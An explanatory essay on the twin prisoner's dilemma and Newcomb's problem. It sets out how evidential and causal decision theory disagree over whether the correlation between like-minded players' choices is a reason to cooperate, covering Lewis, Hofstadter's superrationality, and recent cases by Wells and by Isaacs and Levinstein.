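# Whether conditioning on the similarity of decision procedures counts as causal influence

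## The prisoner's dilemma against someone who reasons as you do

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Two players who reason alike must each choose whether to cooperate or act selfishly. They cannot communicate or otherwise affect each other, and both know all of this. Each would do better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated than if both acted selfishly. That conflict is the puzzle in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The twin version adds a second puzzle, because each player can treat its own choice as a sign of what the other will choose.

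Some philosophers think that sign only helps a player predict the other's choice. Others think it gives a player a reason to cooperate, even though cooperating does not affect the other player. A few describe the connection between the choices as a kind of control, or even as causation. The dispute goes back to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, which included a prisoner's dilemma between twins, and a 1979 paper by David Lewis.

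Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, replaced the usual prison sentences with money. Each player may take a thousand dollars from a transparent box (defect) or decline it (cooperate). Declining earns a player nothing but gives the other player a million dollars. So you get a million if and only if the other player declines the thousand, and nothing you do now affects whether they do.

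| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get $1,000,000; the other gets $1,000,000 | You get $0; the other gets $1,001,000 |
| **You defect** | You get $1,001,000; the other gets $0 | You get $1,000; the other gets $1,000 |

If the other player cooperates, you get $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get $1,000 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting leaves you $1,000 better off in either case, so decision theorists say that it dominates cooperating. The other player can reason the same way, and if you both act on this argument, you each get $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 you would each have got if you had both cooperated.

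### Correlation without contact

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of a dominance argument that goes badly wrong. A student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as fixed when studying changes how likely each of them is. A dominance argument requires the possibilities in the columns to be independent of the choices in the rows, but "independent" has more than one meaning.

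The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes three kinds of independence between propositions. Two propositions are logically independent if every combination of their truth and falsity is possible. The first is probabilistically independent of the second if learning the second would leave the probability of the first unchanged. The first is causally independent of the second if the second has no causal influence on it. Whether a student passes is logically independent of whether she studies, since she might study and fail or pass without studying, but it depends on her studying both probabilistically and causally.

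The twin case splits the last two senses apart. The other player's choice is causally independent of yours, because the story says so. It is not probabilistically independent. Say you are 90 percent confident that the two of you will choose alike, whichever way you go. Then the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.9 on the supposition that you cooperate and 0.1 on the supposition that you defect. (Logical independence holds too, so long as the likeness is imperfect. If the two players are by definition the same deterministic program running on the same input, the two mismatched cells of the table contradict the description of the case.)

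Supposing something in this way is called conditioning on it. The probability of B conditional on A, written P(B | A), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A. Conditioning on A revises the probability of everything A is evidence about, including A's own causes. Two events can therefore be evidence about each other even if neither influences the other, because they may have a common cause, an earlier factor that produces both.

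Richard Jeffrey, who developed the form of decision theory based on conditional probabilities, works through such a case in *Decision*. He uses the hypothesis that smoking does not cause lung cancer and that a gene inclines people to both. The statistician R. A. Fisher urged serious consideration of this hypothesis in 1959, but it turned out to be false. Suppose the bad version of the gene raises the chance of smoking from 0.5 to 0.9 and the chance of cancer from 0.01 to 0.2, and your probability of having it is 0.3. Your probability of cancer is then about 0.093 if you smoke and 0.025 if you do not. It is nearly four times as high if you smoke, even though smoking does not cause cancer under this hypothesis.

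The twins have the same structure. Their shared reasoning causes both choices, and neither choice causes the other. A figure like 0.9 could arise if the shared reasoning is equally likely to favour cooperating or defecting, and each player independently acts on it about 94.7 percent of the time. The two choices will then match about nine times in ten. Conditioning on your own cooperation raises the probability that the shared reasoning favours cooperating from 0.5 to 0.947, which in turn raises the probability that the other player cooperates from 0.5 to 0.9.

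A high matching rate does not by itself establish this structure. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that your cooperation might accompany your partner's because yours induces it, as can happen when the same two people play many rounds and each responds to the other's previous move. The twin case rules this out because there is only one round and the players have no contact. Lewis notes that two players may be alike because both are rational, or because both are prone to the same sorts of irrationality.

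### What the two theories compute

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells you to choose the act on whose performance you would expect the best outcome. Its formula weights the value u of each outcome by the probability of the state S conditional on the act A:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Jeffrey defines the desirability of an act as its expected utility conditional on doing it. To calculate this for the running example, we can assume that value is proportional to money and that the two players' choices have a 0.9 chance of matching.

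- V(cooperate) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- V(defect) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT favours cooperating by almost $800,000.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells you to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Its proponents have written the formula in several ways. The version that Lewis gave in 1981 uses dependency hypotheses, each of which is a full account of how the things you care about depend causally on your options. Writing K for such a hypothesis, the formula is:

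U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

The probabilities here are unconditional, meaning that you use your present confidence in each hypothesis without revising it on the supposition that you cooperate or defect. Only two hypotheses matter in the twin case: that the other player will cooperate whatever you do, and that they will defect whatever you do. Let q be your probability for the first.

- U(cooperate) = q × $1,000,000
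- U(defect) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

CDT's calculation puts the dominance argument in numerical form, since defecting is worth exactly $1,000 more than cooperating whatever the value of q. If you think the other player is 50% likely to cooperate, cooperating is worth $500,000 and defecting is worth $501,000. If you are nearly sure they will cooperate, both values are close to $1 million and the difference is still $1,000.

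An older version makes the contrast with EDT easier to see. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, a letter he had written in 1972, proposed replacing the probability of S given A with the probability of a conditional: if I were to do A, S would be the case. To evaluate that conditional you imagine a world like the actual one up to the moment of choice, then change the choice, and let things run on from there. The other player's reasoning stays as it was, so the probability that the other player would cooperate if you did is just the probability that the other player will cooperate. (The notation do(A), from causal modelling, expresses a similar idea, with the choice set from outside.)

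Your choice is still evidence about what the other player does. Stalnaker adds that someone who has made the dominant choice in a problem of this kind should, if asked, bet against getting the million. Likewise, a defector who accepts CDT can be quite sure that the other player has also defected. The two theories agree about what each choice indicates but disagree about whether that evidence should count in deciding what to do.

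The same disagreement arises over how to draw the payoff table. Schmidtz and Wright give a second version whose columns are "partner plays like you" and "partner plays unlike you". In the first column, cooperating yields $1,000,000 and defecting yields $1,000. In the second, cooperating yields nothing and defecting yields $1,001,000. Neither option dominates in this version, and anyone who assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first column will want to cooperate. Both tables are accurate. An evidential theorist objects to the original because its columns are not probabilistically independent of your choice, while a causal theorist objects to the new one because which column you are in is partly up to you, since your partner's choice is already fixed and yours determines whether the two match.

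### Two Newcomb problems side by side

In 1969 Nozick published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and a closed box holds either a million or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it predicted you would take that box alone. Taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more whatever the closed box contains, but nearly everyone who takes both finds the closed box empty, and nearly everyone who takes only the closed box finds a million.

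Other writers had noticed that Newcomb's problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Lewis argued that the two are the same problem, "inessential trappings aside". He described your position in the dilemma with three conditions. First, you can take a thousand or leave it. Second, you may also get a million, but nothing you do now affects whether you will. Third, you get the million if and only if the other player does not take their thousand. Newcomb's problem shares the first two conditions, but in the third, you get the million if and only if someone predicts that you will not take your thousand. Lewis closed that gap by removing the inessential features of the prediction one at a time.

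1. The prediction need not come before the choice. Putting it in the past is a vivid way to guarantee that you cannot affect it, but a forecast made at the same time or later would serve as well, provided you had no influence on it.
2. Nobody needs to make a prediction at all. It is enough that some process goes on whose result could support one, and that the million depends on the result. A machine could deliver the money without anyone forming a belief about you.
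3. The best process of this kind is simulation. Make a replica of you, put it in a replica of your situation, and see whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus.
4. The replica need not be a good one. A poor copy still has some predictive power.
5. The replica that is easiest to come by is another person in the same predicament, such as your fellow prisoner.

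With the last step the third condition of Newcomb's problem has become the third condition of the dilemma. The other player's choice plays the part of the prediction for you, and yours plays the same part for the other player, which gives one Newcomb problem for each of them. (Lewis himself would defect, and take both boxes.)

Step 4 carries a good deal of weight, since fellow prisoners are seldom much like duplicates. How poor can the replica be before EDT and CDT stop disagreeing? Let a be your probability that the two choices match if you defect, and b your probability that they match if you cooperate. Write M for the value of the million and K for the value of the thousand. By the evidential formula, cooperating is worth bM. Defecting is worth K for certain, plus M if the choices fail to match, which comes to K + (1 − a)M. Cooperating is therefore better when

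bM > K + (1 − a)M, or equivalently (a + b)/2 > (1 + r)/2, where r = K/M.

The left-hand side is your own estimate of the replica's average reliability. If value is proportional to money, r is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005. The theories therefore conflict if the replica does better than a coin toss by even slightly more than one case in two thousand.

Readers of *Scientific American* had found the same number five years earlier. Nozick reviewed their letters about Newcomb's problem in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column by Gardner. Many of those who would take only the closed box saw no puzzle and said they would do so for any predictor with at least a 0.5005 chance of being right. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking the closed box alone and 37 favoured taking both.

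The threshold is this low only because Lewis made the million a thousand times the size of the temptation. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses more traditional stakes: both prisoners serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent, but if only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. The same method, with equal reliability for both choices, gives a threshold of two thirds. Below the threshold, defecting is the right choice under both theories. Lewis allows that such a case might still count as a version of Newcomb's problem, since it meets the conditions, but the two theories agree about what to do. Many real prisoner's dilemmas may be like that, whereas the theories are certain to conflict in the twin case.

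### Cause, reason and control

The first of three easily confused questions about the twins is whether your choice causes the other player's. Under Lewis's second condition, it does not, and most parties to the dispute accept this as part of the story. But this answer relies on a settled notion of causation, which not everyone grants. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) uses the tension between causal and evidential principles of choice to motivate a modest subjectivism about causation.

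Another question is whether the link between the choices gives you a reason to act. EDT and CDT disagree about this. The answer doesn't depend on the first question, because an evidential theorist can agree that you have no influence over the other player and still count the $900,000 in favour of cooperating.

Whether the link counts as control is a further question. Someone might cooperate because cooperating is good news, without claiming to have brought anything about. Leslie (1991) makes a stronger claim. He imagines a universe with two matching halves and a double of himself in the far one, and says that he can "quasi-cause" what the double does. He concedes with the prefix that this is not true causation, but writes that if he wants a bird killed over there, all he has to do is throw a stone in the right way over here.

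## The case that similarity only improves your prediction

Causal decision theorists hold that your similarity to your twin only helps you predict what your twin will do. Your choice is evidence about your twin's choice but has no effect on it. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981, first published 1978) distinguished two ways of valuing an act. An act's news value, V, is how much you would welcome the news that you were going to perform it. Its utility, U, is how much good you would expect it to bring about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, cooperating with a twin is auspicious but not efficacious. Lewis would defect however alike the two players were and however certain they were of choosing alike, so the disagreement remains even if the 0.9 in the running example becomes 1.

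### What the other player would have done anyway

Suppose you both cooperate and you get $1,000,000. If you had defected, the other player would still have cooperated, and you would have had $1,001,000. Now suppose you both defect and you get $1,000. If you had cooperated, the other player would still have defected, and you would have had nothing. So defecting never causes you to miss out on the million.

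Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), traced the dispute over Newcomb's problem to two kinds of conditional. People who would take only the closed box rely on indicative conditionals: if I leave the thousand, I will end up with a million dollars, and if I take both boxes, I won't. Lewis accepted those conditionals but thought a choice should depend on counterfactual ones: if I took only one box, I would be a thousand dollars poorer than I will be after taking both.

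The argument needs a particular reading of "would". People sometimes reason from a supposed change back to its causes. *Two-boxing is irrational*, which criticizes CDT, gives the example of someone who is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. If this person had got up at six instead of eight, they would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. On this "backtracking" reading, if you had defected, your twin would probably have defected too. Lewis excludes such readings, and the paper concedes that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that their conditionals do not backtrack. But the causal theorist still needs a reason to think that these are the conditionals to choose by.

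James Joyce's 1999 version of CDT replaces the conditionals with a procedure called imaging, which Lewis had introduced in 1976. Conditioning on an act discards every possibility in which you do something else and scales up the rest in proportion. Imaging instead moves the probability of each discarded possibility to the nearest one in which you perform the act, with causal relations determining which is nearest. Since your choice has no effect on the other player's, the nearest possibility is the one in which the other player does the same as before. If you start out equally likely to cooperate or defect and the choices match nine times in ten, the two procedures give these results:

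| | Before supposing anything | Conditioning on your cooperating | Imaging on your cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Only you cooperate** | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Only the other cooperates** | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both defect** | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Under imaging, the probability that the other player cooperates stays at 0.5. This makes the causal theorist's position precise, but it is not an independent argument for that position, because the causal facts were used to decide which possibilities are nearest.

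### The friend at the window

Causal theorists have another argument that does not depend on conditionals. Suppose the other player has already chosen, and a friend of yours saw the choice. The friend knows everything you know and cares only about how much money you end up with. The friend hopes you will defect whatever the other player chose, because defecting gets you an extra thousand if the other player cooperated and at least a thousand if the other player defected. You can therefore work out the friend's advice without asking for it. It seems perverse to cooperate when someone who is better informed than you, and who wants what you want, is bound to hope that you defect.

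A follower of EDT can agree that the friend's advice is right for anyone who knows what the friend knows. Once you know what the other player did, your choice is no longer evidence about it, so EDT also recommends defecting. Until then, your choice is still evidence, and a follower of EDT sees no reason to act on information you do not have.

Wells illustrates an awkward consequence of that answer in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) with a case called Viewcomb. It is Newcomb's problem, except that you can look inside the closed box before choosing and must pay a fee not to look. An evidential agent knows that she will take both boxes if she looks, whatever she sees, so looking is a sign that the box is empty. With a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, she expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she does not, so she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking.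 A causal agent looks and takes both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

Wells points out that evidential agents still end up richer than causal agents in Viewcomb, even after paying the fee, so the case does not refute EDT outright.

### Good news that prevents no cancer

Fisher's smoking gene, which inclines people both to smoke and to get cancer, illustrates the same point without another player or a predictor. *The Case Against the Cigarette* defines a cause of disease, for practical purposes, as a factor whose removal from the environment would make the disease less frequent. Under Fisher's hypothesis, smoking doesn't meet that definition. On Jeffrey's figures, you would expect 67 cases of cancer among a thousand people, and still 67 if all of them gave up smoking.

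Now consider someone who enjoys smoking and believes the hypothesis. Abstaining would lower her own probability of cancer from about 0.093 to 0.025. If cancer is more than about fifteen times as bad as smoking is pleasant, the evidential formula favours abstaining. But she either has the gene or does not, and her risk is the same in each case whether she smokes or not. She would be giving up a pleasure in exchange for an encouraging sign. (Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" is an attempt to show that EDT would let her smoke after all, because her craving has already given her the evidence.)

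Causal theorists say that cooperating with a twin is the same mistake, because you give up a thousand dollars for a sign that the other player has cooperated. In his 1981 paper *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis called this an irrational policy of "managing the news" about matters you can't control.

Lewis says that people who cooperate with a like-minded partner believe "justifiably" that the partner will probably cooperate too. On this objection, the correlation is real and 0.9 is the correct conditional probability. But Lewis denies that this probability should weight the outcomes when you choose. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the formulas for EDT and CDT so that they differ only in this weighting. Let K be a possible state of everything your act A does not influence, including the other player's choice. EDT weights K by P(K | A), and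 CDT weights it by P(K).

Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem does not prove it. If you want to know how well off you would be after performing A, you should consider only the possibilities in which you perform A, and the probability of a state K among those is P(K | A). But if A cannot affect K, it can seem odd to let A change K's weight, which suggests using P(K) instead. Each formula looks natural from its own starting point, so accusing EDT of managing the news in the twin case comes close to restating the disagreement.

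Some causal theorists also think that Lewis's prohibition is too broad. In *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news* (2020), Gallow distinguishes news that your world is a good one from news that your act would improve it. Gallow thinks you should ignore the first kind but heed any sign that an act would make things worse. This revision makes no difference in the twins' case, because although cooperating is a sign that you are in a good situation, defecting would improve every situation by exactly $1,000.

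### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Most people who cooperate with their twins get a million dollars, and most people who defect get a thousand. Evidential theorists ask why defectors end up with less money if defecting is the rational choice.

Lewis, defending those who take both boxes, replied that they never had a choice about whether to get the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". In the twin case, a typical cooperator has a partner who cooperates, so the choice is between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. A typical defector has a partner who defects, so the choice is between nothing and $1,000. The cooperators took the worse of their two options and the defectors took the better, but the cooperators had much better options to begin with.

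Wells supports this reply with a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts a million dollars in the closed box if you have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, the one-boxers will be far richer on average. But nobody would conclude that they chose well, because they were lucky in their eye colour and left a thousand dollars in the other box.

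Bluecomb shows that the richer group need not be the more rational one. But it is less effective against EDT itself, because you know your own eye colour, so your choice is no evidence about the contents of the box. As Wells notes, EDT recommends taking both boxes here. An evidential theorist can therefore say that Newcomb's problem and the twin case are relevantly different from Bluecomb, because in those cases your choice is still evidence about which options you have been given.

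Lewis did not think his reply should persuade the other side, and he argued that the dispute was a standoff. His argument was that no predictor could keep a promise to reward whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standards. If you believed that a choice would bring a million, EDT would count it as rational, and it would no longer qualify for the reward. So an evidential agent, unlike the causal agent in Newcomb's problem, can never expect when she chooses that only people she considers irrational will be rich. The two agents can therefore disagree about whether her wealth is a sign of good judgement without either being inconsistent.

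Judging decision theories by wealth is a problem for the evidential theorist too. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the riches of evidential agents do not vindicate EDT because their success does not generalise. In Viewcomb, for example, agents who look in the closed box for free and then take only that box, even when they see that it is empty, end up richer on average than evidential agents, but no evidential theorist recommends doing this.

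CDT can also account for some of the appeal of cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a causal theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before facing Newcomb's problem, but still irrational to take one box when the time comes. Likewise, if someone were going to copy you tomorrow, you would have a causal reason to become a cooperator today, because the copy would inherit that disposition. By the time you face your twin, it is too late to influence the copy in this way.

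### Wells's coin toss

If the defectors are poor only because they had worse options, a fair comparison would give both kinds of agent the same opportunities. Wells designed a problem to do this. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You must take the box, either for free or by paying $3,000, which gets you nothing extra.

After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether you will pay for the box, and then sets a light. If the box contains the cheque and the predictor forecasts that you will take the box for free, the light goes on. If the box contains the bill and the predictor forecasts that you will pay, the light stays off. In the other two cases, the predictor sets the light by a second coin toss. You can look at the light before you choose, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.

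Before you see the light, your choice is no evidence about what is in the box. But the light depends on both the contents and the forecast. Once you have seen it, anything that tells you about the forecast, including your own choice, also tells you about the contents. With a perfect predictor, the evidential values are:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| **Before seeing the light** | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
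| **Light on** | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| **Light off** | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If an evidential agent looks, she will pay for the box whatever she sees. She can foresee this, so she expects to lose $2,000 by looking. She therefore pays the fee, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average. Both face the same coin odds, and the evidential agent can see in advance that she will do worse.

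One answer is that the evidential agent loses only because she cannot commit in advance. If she could commit to looking at the light and then taking the box for free, EDT would recommend that, and she would do as well as the causal agent. Wells replies that the causal agent cannot commit in advance either, yet does better, so this shared inability cannot explain the difference between them.

Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, gave a different answer in 2019. He argued that the two agents have different beliefs about what they will do after looking, so they do not face the same decision problem and their winnings are not comparable. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this answer even though they reject EDT. But cooperators and defectors in the twin case also tend to have different expectations about their own choices. If that difference is enough to undermine Wells's comparison, it seems to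 undermine the evidential theorist's "why ain'cha rich?" argument as well.

### Paying to make bad news less bad

Isaacs and Levinstein designed a case to show EDT recommending that someone pay only for better news. John is a captive who will go free if a fair coin landed heads and be tortured if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is green with 90 percent probability if the coin landed heads and red with 90 percent probability if it landed tails. Whenever he sees red, he can pay a dollar to guarantee that the light in any later round will also be red. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he will make the same decision whenever he sees red. He now sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

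If John is someone who doesn't pay, his red light means a 0.9 probability of torture. If he is someone who pays, the light may be red only because he paid in the previous round, so it is a weaker sign of torture. How much weaker depends on how John should reason about not knowing which round he is in, and on one minority view it is no weaker at all. To avoid that dispute, Isaacs and Levinstein make the light bright in one round and dim in the other, and use another coin toss to decide the order. The probability of torture is then 0.9 if he does not pay and about 0.867 if he does. EDT therefore recommends paying if John cares enough about avoiding torture compared with keeping a dollar. But the coin has already landed, and people who pay face torture exactly as often as people who do not.

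In Viewcomb, the evidential agent at least pays to prevent a later choice that she now regards as a mistake, whereas John has no later choice to prevent. Isaacs and Levinstein add that John's case works equally well with a twin instead of memory loss, provided both twins are sure they will choose alike.

Ahmed had argued in 2021 that "ostrich-like", the word Lewis's charge suggests, has several meanings. He would reserve it for a theory that recommends manipulating your beliefs directly, for instance with a pill that makes you think all is well, and EDT does not recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill, but they think EDT is wrong about John, whatever the mistake is called. They acknowledge that adding a ratifiability requirement, roughly that an act should still look best once you have decided on it, would plausibly change EDT's advice. They are sceptical of the requirement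 because it sometimes rules out every available act.

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues give another recent argument for acting on EDT. They argue that an altruist who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is right should follow EDT when the two conflict, even if she thinks CDT considerably more likely. Their reason is that she should hedge, giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. This doesn't answer the charge that EDT manages the news, because someone could accept the argument and still suspect EDT of doing so.

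John's case is strong evidence against the evidential formula, but it does not settle whether to cooperate with a twin. People who pay in John's position fare no better than those who refuse, while people who cooperate with their twins end up richer than those who don't. Under functional decision theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that this theory agrees with CDT that John should keep his dollar and with EDT that you should take one box in Newcomb's problem. So one can reject paying for good news and still think there is a reason to cooperate.

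## The case for cooperating without any causal claim: superrationality and evidential decision theory

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that ideally rational players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma would cooperate, even though none of them can affect the others. His argument comes from a June 1983 column in *Scientific American*, which Hofstadter (1985) reprinted in *Sanity and Survival* with later comments. It has five steps:

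1. All the players face the same problem with the same information, and each decides by reasoning alone.
2. A valid argument is valid for everyone, so if reasoning leads one player to an answer, it leads every player to that answer.
3. The players will therefore all cooperate or all defect.
4. Each player gets more if all cooperate than if all defect.
5. So the rational answer is to cooperate.

Hofstadter compares this to long division. Two schoolchildren in different parts of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without any contact. Before starting, either child can be sure that correct working will give them both the same answer.

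Causal decision theorists can accept the first three steps. They also expect two rational players to choose alike, but they expect both to defect. They reject the move from step 4 to step 5.

Hofstadter calls players who reason the way he does superrational. They must be rational, count on one another's rationality, count on the others doing the same, and so on without end. He handles this regress by defining superrational thinkers recursively, as those who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. In practice, a player notices that the situation is symmetric and then asks which answer would be best if everyone gave it.

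The mathematician Bob Wolf, a friend of Hofstadter's, invented a game that shows how much cooperation depends on this mutual confidence. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, and anyone who pushes a button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Nobody can gain by exploiting the others. But if you think each of the other nineteen has an independent 88 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them will is only about 9 percent, and you should push. Anyone who suspects that others are wavering has a reason to waver too, a process Hofstadter calls "reverberant doubt".

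The best common answer can also be to cooperate with a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose two players get $3 each for cooperating and $1 each for defecting, while a lone defector gets $5 and the lone cooperator nothing. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest when p is 1. But if the lone defector got $10, each would expect 1 + 8p − 6p² dollars, and the best common value of p would be two thirds. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) includes a condition that excludes such cases: the average of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs must be less than the reward for mutual cooperation. The running example meets this condition, since the average is $500,500 and the reward is $1,000,000.

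### Twenty friends and a prize from *Scientific American*

Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends, with real money from the magazine. Each had to phone in a single letter, C or D, without consulting anyone. He scored each answer against those of the nineteen other players, using the $3, $1, $5 and $0 payoffs. Each player would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. A lone defector would get $95.

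Fourteen people defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each. The cooperators got $15 each, which was less than they would have got if everyone had defected.

Hofstadter had expected most of his friends to cooperate, and he thought those who did cooperate had the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Another player did not want to go on record as a defector, and a third flipped a coin.

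Scott Buresh came close to Hofstadter's argument but defected. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and concluded that six or seven people would cooperate. He calculated that defecting against that many cooperators would pay about three times as much as cooperating. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had used his own mind to predict the others' inclinations but had not considered that they might then make the same calculation.

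The contest was a poor test of how superrational players would behave. Hofstadter told his friends that they were all about equally bright, but later wished he had added that they were all highly rational and that everyone was being told this.

### How EDT gets there

EDT can recommend cooperating without assuming that there is only one rational answer. It requires only a high enough credence that the other players will choose as you do, whatever the reason for the match.

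In Hofstadter's contest, let c be the share of the other players you expect to cooperate if you cooperate, and d the share you expect to cooperate if you defect. The expected payoff is 19 × 3c dollars for cooperating and 19 × (1 + 4d) dollars for defecting, so EDT recommends cooperating when 3c is greater than 1 + 4d. The table shows how the recommendation depends on your beliefs about the other players.

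| What you believe about the others | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All will choose as you do** | $57.00 | $19.00 | Cooperate |
| **Each has a 90% chance of choosing as you do** | $51.30 | $26.60 | Cooperate |
| **You are a random member of a group about which you know nothing** | $38.00 | $44.33 | Defect |
| **A third will cooperate whatever you do** | $19.00 | $44.33 | Defect |

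In the third row, you start out treating every possible rate of cooperation in the group as equally likely, and your own choice counts as a sample of one. Cooperating raises the rate you expect from a half to two thirds, and defecting lowers it to a third. Either way, each other player has a two-thirds chance of matching you. With these payoffs, that chance must exceed five sevenths, or about 71 percent, for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff. (For Lewis's million and thousand, the threshold was 50.05 percent.) So an evidential theorist could consistently have defected in Hofstadter's contest.

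In *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, Hammond (2008) considers a large population in which only some people reason evidentially. The rest defect anyway, so the evidential reasoners can't expect the share of cooperators to exceed their own share. With Hofstadter's payoffs, they can do better than under universal defection only if more than a third of the other players also reason evidentially. Hofstadter's six cooperators fell short of that threshold, since each had only five fellow cooperators among nineteen other players.

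### Partial likeness, unequal stakes and shared mistakes

Hofstadter's argument is meant for players whose reasoning is the same in every relevant respect. It doesn't cover someone who is 70 percent likely to think as you do. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, starts with exact copies and gradually makes them less alike. One copy has lost a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and another reads the instructions in a different font. Their decisions remain strongly correlated as long as the differences don't affect their reasoning. Oesterheld treats common rationality as a special case of correlation and prefers to argue from similarity, which doesn't require showing that all the players are rational.

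The correlation here is a feature of your beliefs. If two copies faced the same decision repeatedly and always chose the same option, their choices would not vary, so there would be no statistical correlation between them. As Oesterheld points out, seeing one copy cooperate would still make you more confident that the other will.

Information about the other players can also weaken your reason to cooperate. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting people's answers tells you that eighteen of your nineteen fellow players will defect. Your own choice now adds almost nothing to what you know about them, so EDT recommends defecting. It would also recommend defecting if the postal worker had predicted that everyone else would cooperate. Partial information can weaken your reason to cooperate too. If you started in the third row of the table and then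 learned that five of the first seven players had defected, your choice would shift the rate of cooperation you expect by only 10 percentage points instead of 33.

Oesterheld thinks this reasoning usually matters little between people on Earth, because they know too much about one another and are too different, but that it could matter between distant civilisations. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who think about such problems as we do but have different values. We can't affect them or observe what they choose. But if we give some weight to their values here, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours where they are. The agents we help need not be the ones who help us, because the argument depends only on correlation. It also requires each side to care about what happens in the other's part of the universe.

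Games with unequal stakes are harder for both approaches. Suppose your transparent box still holds $1,000 but the other player's holds $900,000. You both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but your situations are no longer the same, so Hofstadter's first step fails. If your credence that your choices match is still 0.9, then under EDT you should cooperate. But for the other player, with the same credence, cooperating is worth $900,000 and defecting is worth $1,000,000, so an evidential twin would defect. Once you realise this, you should expect them to defect whatever you do, and you can no longer rely on the 0.9 credence.

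Unlike Hofstadter's second step, EDT also applies when the players are alike because they share a bias or a superstition. The second step fails there because a bad argument need not persuade everyone. Yet Hofstadter relied on this looser kind of similarity when he predicted the result of his contest. After seven calls, with five people defecting and two cooperating, he considered whether he could project a final split of about fourteen to six. He compared this to television networks predicting a national election from early returns in a few towns. The networks can do this because voters across the country face similar pressures, whether or not they reason well.

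### Does Hofstadter ever claim influence?

Neither argument requires your choice to affect anyone else's. EDT's formula uses only the probability of the other player's choice given yours, and Hofstadter's argument assumes only that good reasoning leads everyone to the same conclusion.

Hofstadter can sound as if he is making a causal claim. He writes "If I choose C, then everyone will choose C" and admits that many people will take this for a belief in voodoo. He replies that the sentence is correct but misleading, because the word "choose" suggests that you could pick an answer and have others follow. He prefers to say that if reasoning guides him to C, it will guide everyone to C. He also denies that his solution depends on "telepathy or bizarre forms of causality".

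His best illustration is a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. You are about to write 49, notice your mistake and write 39 instead. You now expect the envelopes to contain 39s, but you don't imagine the numbers inside them changing.

In a column that September, Hofstadter wrote that people who know they are typical must act as if their actions were to be "multiplied many-fold", and added, "because they inevitably will be". Taken literally, this means cooperating produces more cooperation. But in the next sentence he says "to sample yourself is to sample the field", which is a claim about evidence. Given his explicit denials in June, the September wording looks like a careless way of making the same point.

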